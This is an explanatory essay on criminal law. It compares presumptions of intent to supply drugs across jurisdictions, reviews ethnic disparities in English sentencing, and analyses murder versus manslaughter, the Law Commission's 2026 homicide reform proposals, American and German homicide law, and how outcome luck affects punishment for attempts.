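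The Charter allows "reasonable limits" on rights if the government can justify them. *Oakes* is famous mainly for its test of when a limit is justified, which Canadian courts still use. The government must show, on the balance of probabilities, that:

- the law's aim is important enough to override a right, which means that it must at least address a "pressing and substantial" concern;
- the measure is rationally connected to that aim, and is not arbitrary or unfair;
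- it impairs the right as little as possible; and
- the harm it does is in proportion to the importance of the aim.

The aim of reducing drug trafficking easily met the first requirement. Section 8 failed the second because it applied to any quantity, and it is irrational to infer from a trace of a drug that someone is a trafficker, so the court did not need to apply the other two. A rule with a threshold, like Singapore's, might meet the second requirement but would have trouble meeting the third, because an evidential burden would impair the right less.

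In the court below, Justice Martin had objected more generally to presumptions of this kind, arguing that if the amount suggests trafficking, a jury can work that out using common sense, and if it does not, the presumption is unfair. This is persuasive, though it overlooks the possible benefit that a fixed rule treats everyone with the same amount alike, while juries may differ.

### *Lambert* and the burden of proof in England

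English law does not presume intent to supply drugs, but section 28 of the 1971 Act appears to place a burden on the accused in a different way. This matters most to couriers. It is easy to prove that someone carrying a bag to another person means to hand it over, so the argument is usually about whether they knew what was in it.

*R. v. Lambert* (2001) concerned a man serving seven years for possessing cocaine with intent to supply. He said he had neither known nor had any reason to believe that his bag contained a controlled drug. Prosecutors had to prove that he had the bag, that he knew something was in it, and that the contents were a controlled drug. Section 28 then allowed an acquittal if he "proves" that he neither knew, suspected nor had reason to suspect that he was carrying a drug. The trial judge told the jury that he had to prove this on the balance of probabilities.

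The House of Lords, then the highest court, held by a majority that a persuasive burden would be incompatible with the presumption of innocence under the European Convention on Human Rights. Under that burden, a jury that thought Lambert's story might well be true, but was probably false, would have had to convict him. The Human Rights Act 1998 requires courts to interpret legislation compatibly with the Convention where possible, so the majority read "proves" as imposing only an evidential burden. Lambert still lost, because his trial had taken place before the Act came into force. Singapore's Court of Appeal, by contrast, said in 2025 that it saw no basis in the constitution for rewriting a presumption in this way.

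Four years after *Lambert*, Parliament tried, in section 2 of the *Drugs Act 2005*, a presumption of intent that placed only the lighter burden on the accused. A jury would have had to assume an intent to supply if the accused had more than a set amount of a drug. If any evidence raised a real question about that intent, prosecutors would have had to prove it beyond reasonable doubt.

The section never came into force. The Home Office's *Post-Legislative Assessment of the Drugs Act 2005* (2010) explains that the government spent the winter of 2005–06 consulting on what the amounts should be. Some respondents worried that people would think it was legal to have less than the set amount. Others feared that police would neglect dealers below that amount, and that dealers would carry less. The presumption might also have made little difference, because few cases relied on quantity alone as evidence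 of dealing. Police chiefs said they could manage without it. Parliament repealed the section with effect from 12 January 2010.

### Where should the line go?

In *On the threshold*, Walsh (2008) agreed that a presumption of intent was problematic but argued that thresholds could have been useful for diverting people from prosecution. Portugal has used a threshold in roughly this way since 2001. Under Law 30/2000, possessing drugs for personal use is an administrative matter, not a crime, if the amount is no more than an average person would use in ten days. The limit is 1 g for heroin, 2 g for cocaine and 25 g for herbal cannabis. A person who sells drugs is still a trafficker, even if they hold less than the limit. Until 2023, someone with more than ten days' supply could be guilty of a crime even if it was all for their own use. Since then, exceeding the limit has only been a sign that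 the drugs may not be for personal use.

| Law | Amount that matters | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, section 17 | More than 2 g of diamorphine | The accused must disprove an intent to traffic |
| Canada, section 8 (struck down) | Any amount | The accused had to disprove an intent to traffic |
| England, section 2 (never in force) | Never set | The accused would have needed only some evidence of personal use |
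| Portugal, since 2023 | More than ten days' supply | Suggests that the drugs may not be for personal use |

How many users a threshold catches depends on how much they buy and keep. *Australian threshold quantities for "drug trafficking"* (Hughes, Ritter and colleagues, 2014) compared Australian thresholds with survey data on what users consume and buy, and found that some were low enough to put users at risk of conviction as traffickers. In New South Wales, the threshold for MDMA, the drug in ecstasy, was 0.75 g, which is the MDMA content of only five tablets if each contains the 150 mg that the Sentencing Council treats as typical. Filler also counted towards the threshold, so fewer than five tablets could be enough to reach it.

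A quantity threshold can catch more users than dealers even if only a small share of users exceed it. Suppose police find drugs on 1,000 people, of whom 100 are dealers and 900 are users. If 60% of the dealers and 10% of the users have more than the threshold amount, that is 60 dealers and 90 users. A presumption of intent to supply would be wrong for 90 of these 150 people, or 60%, and would miss the other 40 dealers.

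Quantity is still useful evidence in this example, because dealers make up 10% of everyone found with drugs but 40% of those over the threshold. That is still far short of proof. A person over the threshold is probably a user, but under a rule like Singapore's they would be convicted of intending to supply unless they could persuade the court otherwise.

Other evidence can narrow the group. If 45 of the 60 dealers and 9 of the 90 users also had scales, empty bags and unexplained cash, five out of six people with all of these would be dealers. The other nine would be users at risk of being wrongly convicted, so juries still need to consider each person's explanation.

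The result also depends on whom the police search. If half of the 1,000 people were dealers, because officers searched only those they had watched making deals, 300 dealers and 50 users would be over the threshold. The presumption would then be correct for six out of every seven people over the threshold. A higher threshold would also spare more users, but it would miss more dealers.

### Ethnicity and prison sentences

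After a conviction, the judge must assess the offender as well as the drugs. The Sentencing Council warns that ethnic minority offenders go to prison for this offence more often than White offenders, and notes that Asian offenders have received longer prison sentences on average.

The Sentencing Council's *Investigating the association between an offender's sex and ethnicity and the sentence* analysed Crown Court sentences for supply offences from 2012 to 2015, taking into account the offender's role, the harm, previous convictions, the guilty plea and many other factors. In a typical case of possessing a Class B drug with intent to supply, about 37 of 100 White offenders would be expected to go to prison, compared with 44 Black and 46 Asian offenders. For Class A drugs the gap was about two in 100, because nearly everyone went to prison. Asian offenders' sentences were about 4% longer than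 White offenders', while Black and White offenders' sentences did not differ in length.

Differences between the cases could still explain part of the gap, because the data did not include everything a judge considers. In *Ethnic Disparities in Sentencing in England and Wales*, Pina-Sánchez and Guilfoyle think such differences are unlikely to explain all of it. In one scenario they discuss, a missing factor would have to raise the chance of prison by at least 10% and apply to at least 70% of White offenders and 84% of Black offenders.

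Poverty does not seem to explain the disparity either. In Crown Court data for 2018 to 2020, ethnic minority drug offenders had a 65% chance of prison, compared with 58% for White offenders with similar records and pleas. Adjusting for neighbourhood deprivation did not change the gap. Of the eight offence types studied, only drug offences showed a substantial disparity.

A likelier source is how judges assess people's character. *Racially Determined Case Characteristics* (Guilfoyle and Pina-Sánchez, 2024) found that judges credited 28% of White drug offenders with remorse, but only 19% of Black drug offenders. They credited 15% of White offenders and 9% of Black offenders with taking steps to tackle addiction or offending. They cited youth or immaturity for 13% of Black offenders and 7% of White offenders. These are raw comparisons, so they may partly reflect real differences between cases.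 For example, a person who denies the offence at trial will find it harder to show remorse.

Researchers disagree slightly about how much of this is due to bias by judges. Pina-Sánchez, Geneletti and colleagues (2024) conclude that the disparities probably reflect direct discrimination. In their review, Pina-Sánchez and Guilfoyle are more open to indirect causes, such as poor reports on offenders by probation officers. Inspectors found that 21 of 51 reports on ethnic minority offenders were inadequate. There is no comparable analysis of magistrates' courts, which impose more than 90% of sentences. Studies of sentencing also cannot detect bias earlier in the process, when police officers, prosecutors and jurors decide whether a few wraps and a set of scales mean someone is a dealer.

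## Why is murder punished more than manslaughter when both leave someone dead?

Murder and manslaughter both involve killing someone, so the difference in punishment cannot come from the harm. In England it comes mostly from intention. Someone who kills while intending to kill or cause really serious injury is guilty of murder and must receive a life sentence. Someone who kills through recklessness, gross negligence or a lesser assault is usually guilty of manslaughter, and the judge chooses the sentence. The main reason for the difference is that setting out to kill someone is worse than endangering them. This is convincing for killers who intended death but less so for those who intended only injury, and law reformers have been trying for twenty years to remove the second group from the most serious category of homicide.

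### Murder and the kinds of manslaughter

Judges developed the definition of murder, and Parliament has never put it in a statute. A killer is guilty of murder only if they intended to kill or to cause serious injury, which can be psychiatric as well as physical. A man who stabs a rival in the chest, wanting him dead, is a murderer. So is a man who breaks a debtor's legs with a bat, wanting him alive and able to pay, if the debtor then dies of a blood clot. Neither needs to have planned the attack, because an intention formed in a second is enough.

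Manslaughter covers most other blameworthy killings. Lawyers call it *voluntary* manslaughter if the killer had the intention required for murder but also has one of three partial defences:

- Loss of control applies if the killer snapped because they feared serious violence, or because of something extremely grave that gave them good reason to feel seriously wronged. A father who kills a man for boasting about abusing his daughter might qualify, if the jury thinks that someone of his age and sex with normal self-restraint might have done the same.
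- Diminished responsibility applies if a recognised medical condition substantially impaired the killer's judgement, self-control or understanding, and helps to explain the killing. Valdo Calocane, who had paranoid schizophrenia, killed three people in Nottingham in 2023. He pleaded guilty to manslaughter on this basis and received an indefinite hospital order, which caused public concern, as Rozenberg, in *Murder, she wrote*, recalls.
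- The third defence is for the survivor of a genuine suicide pact who killed the other person.

In involuntary manslaughter, the killer lacks the intention required for murder. Reckless manslaughter means killing someone while aware of a risk of death or serious injury. One of the few examples is *Lidar* (2000), in which a man drove off with another man hanging from his car window, and the second man fell under a wheel.

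Gross negligence manslaughter requires a duty of care and an extremely bad breach of it, but no awareness of the danger. In the leading case, *Adomako*, an anaesthetist failed for several minutes to notice that a patient's breathing tube had come loose. The risk of death must also have been obvious to a reasonable person in the same position. Honey Rose, an optometrist, did not properly examine the back of a boy's eyes, and he died five months later of a condition that the examination would have revealed. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2017 because the risk has to be obvious from what the person knew, and she did not know what the examination would have shown.

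The negligence must also have caused the death. Ceon Broughton gave his girlfriend a hallucinogenic drug at a music festival in 2017 and failed to get her medical help when she became gravely ill. An expert put her chance of survival with prompt treatment at 90%. The Court of Appeal quashed Broughton's manslaughter conviction in 2020, because a 10% chance that she would have died anyway left a reasonable doubt. The Law Commission gives this case as an example of how hard it is to prove that a drug supplier caused a death.

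The last type is unlawful act manslaughter, which means causing a death by committing a crime that carries an obvious danger of some harm. If a man punches a stranger and the stranger falls, hits his head on the kerb and dies, the man is guilty even if he expected to cause only a bruise.

### How far apart are the sentences?

For murder, judges set the minimum term using starting points that Parliament laid down in Schedule 21 to the Sentencing Code. For manslaughter, they use guidelines from the Sentencing Council.

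| Killing by an adult | Starting point | What the figure means |
|---|---|---|
| Murder with a gun, or for money | 30 years | Minimum time in prison |
| Murder with a knife brought to the scene | 25 years | Minimum time in prison |
| Most other murders | 15 years | Minimum time in prison |
| Manslaughter by diminished responsibility | 7, 15 or 24 years | Whole sentence |
| Manslaughter by loss of control | 5, 8 or 14 years | Whole sentence |
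| Unlawful act manslaughter | 2, 6, 12 or 18 years | Whole sentence |
| Gross negligence manslaughter | 2, 4, 8 or 12 years | Whole sentence |

The worst murders, such as the sexually motivated murder of an abducted child, have a starting point of life without release. The starting point for manslaughter depends on culpability and is often 6 years for a fatal punch.

The gap between sentences for murder and manslaughter is wider than it looks, because a murderer serves the whole minimum term and may not be released even then, whereas a person with a fixed sentence usually leaves prison part of the way through it. If release comes after two-thirds of a fixed sentence, a 15-year minimum term is equivalent to a fixed sentence of more than 22 years. The average minimum term also rose from about 13 years in 2000 to about 21 years in 2021.

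Sally Challen's case shows how much a sentence can depend on whether a killing is classed as murder or manslaughter. She killed her husband with a hammer in 2010, after decades of his controlling behaviour. A jury convicted her of murder, and her minimum term after an appeal was 18 years. In 2019 the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction because of new psychiatric evidence. Prosecutors then accepted a plea of manslaughter, and the new sentence was nine years and four months, which she had already served.

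Some of the variation in sentences does not reflect intention. Someone who carries a knife to a street fight and kills with it faces a starting point of 25 years, while a man who kills his wife with a knife from their kitchen faces 15. The Law Commission notes concerns that the 25-year starting point, introduced in 2010, has made killings at home seem less serious.

### Why intention counts for so much

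A person who intends to kill someone adapts to reach that goal. If the first shot misses, they fire again. A reckless driver who narrowly misses a cyclist drives on, probably relieved. The person trying to kill is therefore more dangerous to the victim and has more control over whether the victim dies. It is also natural to blame people most for what they were trying to do.

Intention is still only a rough guide to blame. A man who smothers his dying wife because she begs him to intends to kill, but many people would think him less blameworthy than a landlord whose tenants die because he ignored repeated warnings about a leaking boiler to save money. English law can reflect this only partly. Schedule 21 allows a shorter minimum term if the killer believed the killing was an act of mercy, but the husband must still receive a life sentence unless he has a partial defence. The Law Commission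 has provisionally decided against a separate offence of mercy killing, because intending to kill is a core feature of murder, but it will consider a possible partial defence later.

### When the killer foresees a death but does not want it

Suppose a man puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance on its cargo. He would be pleased if the passengers survived, but he knows that they almost certainly will not. It would be strange to call this anything less than murder. English law can reach that result through the *Woollin* test, because he knows the deaths are virtually certain.

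Stephen Woollin lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing his skull. The prosecution did not claim that he wanted to cause serious injury. The trial judge told the jury it could find the intent required for murder if Woollin had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The House of Lords held that this was wrong because a person who knowingly takes a substantial risk may be only reckless. It replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter.

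Critics usually complain that under the test a jury *may* find intention, with no guidance on when it should refuse. The academics Victor Tadros and Andrew Ashworth make this criticism, according to the Law Commission's call for evidence, *Homicide law* (2025). In *Matthews* (2003), two men had thrown a student who could not swim off a bridge into a river. The Court of Appeal upheld their convictions but said that the trial judge had been wrong to tell the jury that it *must* find intention if the men had foreseen death as virtually certain.

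In 2006 the Law Commission defended the jury's discretion as a drawback worth accepting to avoid a more complicated set of rules. The discretion is useful in some cases, such as that of a mother on the top floor of a burning building who throws her baby out of the window, knowing that the fall will almost certainly kill him but that the fire definitely will. Few jurors would want to say she intended to kill him. But a defence for people in her position would deal with this more openly than a vague definition of intention. Tadros would define intention narrowly and then list other states of mind that are bad enough for murder. The Model Penal Code does something similar by treating knowledge as a separate level of fault.

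### Killers who meant only serious injury

The debtor's attacker is a murderer under what the Law Commission has called the serious harm rule, even if he never considered that the debtor could die. The House of Lords confirmed the rule in *Cunningham* (1981), where Lord Edmund-Davies thought it strange that someone could commit murder by deliberately breaking another person's arm, since a broken arm hardly ever kills.

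Critics argue that convicting an attacker of murder when he chose only to injure blames him for a death he did not choose. They also object that he receives the same mandatory sentence as a contract killer. The Law Commission has evidence that the public misunderstands the offence, because people usually assume that a murderer meant to kill.

Defenders of the rule that an intention to cause serious injury is enough for murder argue that bodies are fragile and unpredictable, so anyone who sets out to maim a person is gambling with that person's life, even without realising it. This argument is convincing for a stab in the stomach but weak for a broken arm. A more practical defence is that an intention to kill is hard to prove, and that without the rule every killer would claim he had only meant to hurt. But prosecutors already have to prove an intention to kill for attempted murder, and juries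 do convict. The rule is also less harsh than it seems, because a judge can reduce the minimum term if the killer intended serious injury rather than death. He is still convicted of murder and sentenced to life, however.

### Killers who meant only a bruise

A person can commit unlawful act manslaughter even without realising that their act is dangerous, because the danger only has to be obvious to a reasonable person. In *Newbury* (1976), two 15-year-old boys pushed a paving stone off a bridge into the path of a train and killed the guard. The House of Lords upheld their manslaughter convictions and ruled that prosecutors did not have to show that the boys had realised anyone might get hurt.

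The effect of harm on punishment is clearest with minor violence. If a shove in a queue causes no injury, the most serious likely charge is common assault, with a maximum of six months in prison. If the shove makes an elderly man fall and die, the charge can be manslaughter, with a maximum of life, even if the person who shoved him never imagined any injury.

The best defence of this is that people who commit an assault have already wronged their victim, so they have less claim to be excused for the result than people who cause a death by accident while behaving lawfully. Judges can also pass a short sentence. This defence works reasonably well for the man outside the pub, who meant to hurt someone and did. It is much weaker for the person in the queue, who was convicted of a homicide offence because of a danger they did not notice.

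### What the Law Commission proposed in 2026

In June 2026 the Law Commission proposed replacing murder and manslaughter with three tiers. First-degree murder would be killing with intent to kill, and only it would carry the mandatory life sentence. Second-degree murder would be killing with intent to cause serious injury, and manslaughter would be the third tier. Both would carry a maximum sentence of life, but judges could choose a shorter one.

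It had recommended three tiers before, in 2006, but with different boundaries. The table compares the two plans.

| Killer | Now | 2006 plan | 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabs a man repeatedly, wanting him dead | Murder | First-degree murder | First-degree murder |
| Tortures a man, knowing that it may well kill him but not wanting it to | Murder | First-degree murder | Second-degree murder |
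| Stabs a man in the hand to injure him seriously, with no thought of death | Murder | Second-degree murder | Second-degree murder |
| Starts a fire to frighten a family, aware of a serious risk of death | Manslaughter | Second-degree murder | Manslaughter |
| Intends to kill, with diminished responsibility | Manslaughter | Second-degree murder | Murder with a partial defence |
| Punches a man once, expecting a bruise | Manslaughter | Manslaughter | Manslaughter |
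| Shoves a man in a queue, not realising he could get hurt | Manslaughter, if the danger was obvious | Assault only | Assault only |

The new plan defines the top tier more simply, as killing with the intention to kill. Its drawback is that the torturer would be in the second tier with the man who stabbed a hand. The Law Commission answers that a judge could still give the torturer a life sentence.

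Two principles support the proposals. Fair labelling requires the name of an offence to describe accurately what the person did wrong. People who intended serious injury should therefore not share a label with those who intended death, but they should still be called murderers in some form, because the harm they intended was close to the harm they caused. Proportionality requires the severest sentence to go only to the most blameworthy killers. Having two offences would also show whether the jury thought the killer meant to kill, which a murder verdict does not show at present.

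The change would also affect accomplices. Currently, a person who helps with an attack, intending the attacker to cause serious injury, is guilty of murder if the attacker kills, even if only the attacker wanted the victim to die. Under the proposals, the attacker could be guilty of first-degree murder and the accomplice of second-degree murder. This matters partly because, as the Law Commission notes, there is growing evidence that the present rules on accomplices disproportionately affect young Black men and boys.

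For unlawful act manslaughter, prosecutors would have to prove that the defendant "intended to cause some injury or was reckless" about it, in the words of the Law Commission's consultation question. The person in the queue would then not be guilty of manslaughter. The change would not affect the man outside the pub, who intended some injury. A strict liability offence could not be the basis for manslaughter either. The wording of gross negligence manslaughter would also change. The present test is circular because jurors must decide whether the conduct was bad enough to be a crime. Under the new test, they would decide whether it was "truly exceptionally bad".

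Under the plan, partial defences would apply only to first-degree murder, on the reasoning that their purpose is to avoid the mandatory life sentence. This has an odd consequence that fits badly with fair labelling. Suppose two women lose control in the same circumstances and fatally stab their abusers, one intending to kill and the other intending only serious injury. The first would be convicted of murder *with a partial defence*, which records that she had an excuse. The second, who intended less, would be convicted of second-degree murder, and her excuse would count only in her sentence. Today both would be guilty of manslaughter.

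### How people have responded

Most responses to the Law Commission's 2025 call for evidence supported three tiers. The Prison Reform Trust (2025), a charity, backed them in principle but had concerns about how they would work. Jarman's *Submission to the Law Commission's call for evidence* (2025) draws on interviews with 66 men serving life for murder. About four-fifths had pleaded not guilty, but only a quarter still denied their guilt when Jarman spoke to them years later. He argues that the present law makes it harder for prisoners to accept responsibility, partly because it treats accomplices as being as blameworthy as killers.

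The defence barrister Allison Summers welcomed the 2026 proposals, writing in *Reform of the law of homicide* (2026) that they would bring "much needed nuance and discretion".

Richard Taylor pointed out that, under the 2006 plan, jurors might agree on second-degree murder for incompatible reasons, some because they accepted a partial defence and others because they thought the killer had meant only serious injury. The judge would then not know which basis to use for sentencing. The Law Commission's 2026 plan mostly avoids this by giving partial defences a separate verdict. Jeremy Horder, who led the 2006 project, later warned that each extra verdict gives juries more to disagree about. He came to prefer a simpler scheme that, like the 2026 plan, confined the top offence to an intention to kill.

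Other critics said the 2006 plan was mainly a way around the mandatory life sentence, which is partly true. If judges could choose the sentence for every murder, they could give the debtor's attacker less than the contract killer, and the only remaining question would be what to call each crime. But the Law Commission has agreed with the government that the mandatory sentence will stay for the most serious murders, so dividing the offence is the main option left.

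The consultation closed on 30 September 2026. A second paper, on defences and sentencing, is due in summer 2027 and the final report in 2028. The government will then decide whether to act, and the outcome is uncertain. After the 2006 report, Lord Phillips, then the most senior judge in England and Wales, called the law of murder "a political hot potato" (Phillips (2007), in *Why we need reform to laws on homicide*). The government later said the time was not right for such a large reform.

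### American degrees of murder and the felony murder rule

Pennsylvania divided murder into degrees in 1794 to limit the death penalty to the worst cases. Most American states and the federal government later did the same. First-degree murder in these systems normally requires premeditation as well as an intention to kill, whereas under the proposal for England the intention would be enough. Second-degree murder then covers other intentional killings and deaths caused by extreme recklessness, such as firing into an occupied house.

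Premeditation does not reliably identify the coldest killers, though it is meant to. In *People v. Anderson* (1968), the Supreme Court of California reduced a man's conviction to second-degree murder because there was too little evidence that he had planned to kill a ten-year-old girl, although he had stabbed her more than 60 times. In *State v. Forrest* (1987), the Supreme Court of North Carolina upheld a first-degree conviction and life sentence for a man who, in tears, had shot his terminally ill father in hospital. The Model Penal Code abandoned degrees of murder, partly because people can plan a killing out of anguish as easily as out of cruelty.

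American law also has a felony murder rule, under which a death during certain serious crimes, typically robbery, burglary, arson, rape or kidnapping, is murder even if nobody intended any injury. Accomplices are often guilty of murder too. In 2003, Ryan Holle of Florida lent his car to a friend, who drove with others to steal a safe from a marijuana dealer's home. One of them beat the dealer's daughter to death while Holle was at his own home. Prosecutors said he knew about the burglary, but he said he had thought the others were joking. The jury convicted him of first-degree murder, and he received life without parole, which the governor later reduced to 25 years.

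Supporters of the rule argue that it deters people from committing dangerous crimes, or at least makes them commit those crimes more carefully. This is plausible for a robber deciding whether to load his gun, but it is hard to see how the rule could have influenced Holle, who was not there and had no control over what happened. He also received a far longer sentence than he would have if nobody had died in the burglary.

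England abolished its version of the felony murder rule in 1957, and Michigan's highest court did the same in 1980. California kept the rule but narrowed it. Since 2019 it has mostly applied only to the person who killed, those who helped the killer and intended a death, and major participants who showed reckless indifference to human life. The English offence of unlawful act manslaughter rests on similar reasoning, because the decision to commit one crime makes a person responsible for a death, but it has a lesser label and a flexible sentence.

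### Germany and the killer's reasons

German law first separates intentional from negligent killing. Negligent killing (*fahrlässige Tötung*) carries a fine or up to five years in prison. Intentional killing is normally *Totschlag*, which carries at least five years. It becomes *Mord*, with a mandatory life sentence, if the killer acted:

- from a particular motive, such as pleasure in killing, sexual gratification, greed or another "base" motive;
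- in a particular manner, namely treacherously, cruelly or by means dangerous to the public; or
- in order to commit another crime or cover one up.

People often translate *Totschlag* as manslaughter, but many killings that count as *Totschlag* would be murder in England. A man who deliberately strangles his brother during a fierce argument may be guilty only of *Totschlag*. Planning is not itself one of the features that make a killing *Mord*.

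German law also has no equivalent of the serious harm rule. A person who means to injure and kills unintentionally commits a separate offence, bodily harm resulting in death, which carries 3 to 15 years if the death was foreseeable, with a lower range for less serious cases. The debtor's attacker and the man outside the pub could both be guilty of it.

In another respect, German law is stricter. Intention in German law includes recognising that death is possible and accepting it, which would usually count as recklessness in English law. In 2016, two men raced through central Berlin at about 160 km/h, ignoring red lights, and one of them hit another car and killed its driver. Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld that racer's conviction for *Mord* in 2020. In England, he would probably have been guilty of manslaughter or causing death by dangerous driving.

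Looking at motive and manner lets the law single out greed and cruelty, which a test of intention alone ignores. But the listed features do not always match how blameworthy the killer is. If a woman who is too frightened to confront her violent husband kills him in his sleep, this can be *Mord*, because taking advantage of an unsuspecting victim is treacherous. A husband who beats his wife to death in an open rage may be guilty only of *Totschlag*. German courts allow a sentence of 3 to 15 years for some treacherous killings in exceptional circumstances, even though the statute mandates life imprisonment. The list dates from 1941, under the Nazi government, and a justice minister's attempt to replace it in 2016 failed.

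## How much should it matter whether the harm actually happens?

A person who tries to kill someone and fails usually gets a shorter sentence than one who succeeds, even if only luck separated them. Philosophers use the term *outcome luck* for factors outside a person's control that determine whether their act causes harm. Most legal systems let outcome luck affect punishment, and legal philosophers disagree about whether they should. The most persuasive view is probably that the two people are equally to blame, but that a state may choose to be lenient with the one who did no harm. That could justify a modest difference in sentence, but some actual differences are enormous, and the largest often affect people who never intended the harm.

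### Failed attempts in England, America and Germany

Under the *Criminal Attempts Act 1981*, a person in England is guilty of an attempt if they intend to commit an offence and do something "more than merely preparatory" to it. That point can come quite late in carrying out a plan. In 1996 the Court of Appeal quashed Gary Geddes's conviction for attempted false imprisonment. A teacher had found him in a school's boys' lavatories, and he had left behind a rucksack containing a kitchen knife, rope and masking tape. The judges had little doubt about his intentions, but he had not approached a pupil.

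Someone who goes far enough towards committing a crime can be convicted of attempting it, even if the crime was impossible. The House of Lords at first resisted this rule, and in 1985 it acquitted a woman who had bought a video recorder she believed was stolen, because prosecutors could not show that it was. A year later, after fierce academic criticism, it reversed its position and upheld the conviction of Pyare Shivpuri, who thought he was carrying heroin or cannabis but had only a harmless vegetable powder.

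The maximum sentence for an attempt is normally the same as for the full offence. Murder is the exception, because a life sentence is compulsory for murder but only the maximum for attempted murder. In practice, judges usually give a lower sentence for any attempt. They normally start from the guideline for the full offence and then reduce the sentence, according to Crimeline's *Michael Morris Wood* (2019), a summary of an appeal about an attempt to cause serious injury.

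The reduction for an attempt can be hard to see. In *R v Paul Hope* (2025), a Court of Appeal case, Hope had taped his mother's mouth, threatened her with a knife and strangled her until she passed out. She survived with bruises and a cut thumb, and he was sentenced to 7 years and 2 months in custody for attempting to cause her grievous bodily harm. The judges accepted that courts should generally reduce a sentence for an attempt. They refused a further reduction because the trial judge had already put the case in the lowest category of harm, although Hope had attempted something worse.

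The American Model Penal Code comes closer to equal treatment. Sarch's *Don't Be Cruel* (2022) explains that it grades most attempts the same as the completed crime, except for the gravest crimes. Attempted murder is therefore only a second-degree felony, with an ordinary maximum of 10 years. Hawaii went a little further. According to the commentary in Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Grading of criminal attempt* (1972), murder was originally the only crime whose attempt carried a different sentence. Hawaii has since removed that exception, and attempted murder now carries a life sentence, as murder does.

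Other places have made the difference large and automatic. In California, most attempts carry half the penalty for the completed crime. Singapore had a similar default rule when *Punishment as Response to Harm* (Abdul Aziz, 2002) described it. Attempted murder there carried 10 years in prison, or life if the victim was hurt, while murder carried the death penalty.

In Germany, section 23 of the Criminal Code lets a court punish an attempt more leniently than the completed offence, but doesn't require it to. For attempted *Mord* (murder), the court can impose 3 to 15 years instead of the mandatory life sentence. Someone who voluntarily abandons an attempt, or voluntarily stops it from succeeding, is not punished for the attempt but can still be punished for any injury already caused.

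### Murder and attempted murder

The Sentencing Council's (2021) revised guideline for attempted murder in England has starting points from 5 to 35 years. Its levels of culpability largely mirror the categories that judges use for murder, so we can compare the sentences for the same attack when the victim dies and when the victim survives. The table converts the starting points into time in prison, assuming that offenders with a fixed sentence leave after two-thirds of it.

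| Attack | Victim dies | Life-changing injury | Other serious harm | No serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting | At least 30 years | 23 years 4 months | 20 years | 16 years 8 months |
| Stabbing with a knife brought to the scene | At least 25 years | 20 years | 16 years 8 months | 13 years 4 months |
| Unplanned stabbing with a knife found there | At least 15 years | 16 years 8 months | 13 years 4 months | 6 years 8 months |

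A man who fires at someone and misses completely can therefore expect to spend more than 16 years in prison, whereas American attempters typically faced five years or less in the 1990s. This shows that English judges give great weight to the intention alone. The outcome still matters, even when the victim survives. In the last row, a stabbing that permanently disables the victim brings two and a half times as long in prison as one that does little damage. The disabling stabbing also brings slightly longer than the minimum for murder, although a murderer has no guarantee of release and remains on licence for life.

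Luck has a larger effect when the attacker means only to injure. Suppose a man takes a knife to a fight and stabs someone, intending serious injury but not death. If the victim recovers fully from an ordinary wound, the starting point for the sentence is 5 years. If the victim bleeds to death, the offence is murder and the starting point is a minimum term of 25 years, though the judge can reduce it because the attacker did not intend to kill.

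### Dangerous driving and fatal drug sales

The gap can be even wider when the offender did not mean to hurt anyone. Sarch imagines two drivers, Jack and Jill, who both knowingly do 55 mph in a 25 mph zone. A child runs into the road in front of Jill and dies, while Jack encounters no one.

In England, if the driving was dangerous, Jack would face a maximum of two years in prison. Jill could get life, since Parliament raised the maximum from 14 years in 2022. The starting point for her sentence would be 3, 6 or 12 years, depending on how bad the driving was. The pattern is the same for less serious mistakes. A careless driver gets a fine and penalty points, but one whose carelessness kills can go to prison for five years.

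American federal law produces a similar jump for drug sales. For a first offender, selling a gram of heroin carries no minimum sentence and a maximum of 20 years. If the buyer dies from using it, the minimum is 20 years and the maximum is life. In federal trafficking cases from fiscal years 2019 to 2023, the average sentence was 149 months when there was an overdose and 76 months otherwise. Fewer than 5% of the people sentenced in the overdose cases had knowingly misdescribed the drug. Most of the sellers and most of the people who overdosed did not know exactly what was in it.

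Because the sentence depends so much on whether someone died, courts have to be precise about what caused the death. Marcus Burrage sold a gram of heroin to Joshua Banka, who took it during a binge on several drugs and died. Medical experts said that the heroin had contributed, but they could not say that Banka would have lived without it. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that this was not enough for the 20-year minimum. Unless the drug alone would have been enough to kill, prosecutors must prove that the person would have survived without it.

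In English law, whether a drug supplier is guilty of manslaughter when a user dies depends on the user's choice. Simon Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to Marco Bosque, who injected himself and died. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the House of Lords quashed Kennedy's manslaughter conviction because Bosque was an informed adult who had freely decided to inject. Kennedy was still guilty of supplying heroin.

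Banka also chose to take the drug, but his choice made no difference to Burrage's appeal. The English rule is fairer to a supplier whose customers know what they are taking, because his sentence does not depend on whether a customer has a weak heart. It offers less protection to someone who sells heroin containing fentanyl, since a buyer who does not know about the fentanyl has hardly made an informed choice, though in many American cases the seller did not know about it either.

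### The argument that luck should not count

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the standard argument for equal punishment. Feinberg (1995), in *Equal Punishment for Failed Attempts*, describes two gunmen with the same hatred of their enemies, the same plan and the same careful aim. One kills. The other misses because a mosquito lands on his nose, or because his enemy is wearing a bulletproof vest. The argument has four steps:

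1. Punishment should be in proportion to how blameworthy a person is.
2. Blame depends on things like beliefs, motives and intentions, and these are identical for the two gunmen.
3. The only difference between them is something that neither controlled.
4. Punishing them differently is therefore arbitrary.

Feinberg would replace murder and attempted murder with a single offence, "Wrongful Homicidal Behavior", which would not require a death. This need not mean harsher sentences. If murderers get 40 years and attempted murderers get 10, a legislature could give both 25.

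The second step is the weak one because it assumes what Feinberg needs to prove. Someone who thinks that killing is worse than trying to kill will say that blame depends on what a person did as well as on their state of mind. Feinberg's offence would also cover people who create an unreasonable risk of killing without noticing it, including many careless drivers. Even with the different degrees he would allow, it would turn a large number of harmless mistakes into crimes against life.

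In *The Criminal Law and the Luck of the Draw* (1994), Sanford Kadish, a Berkeley criminal lawyer, compares basing punishment on whether the harm happens to halving the punishment for crimes committed under a half-moon. He argues that such a rule would make sense only if it helped to prevent crime or followed from some principle of justice, and that the rule on outcomes does neither.

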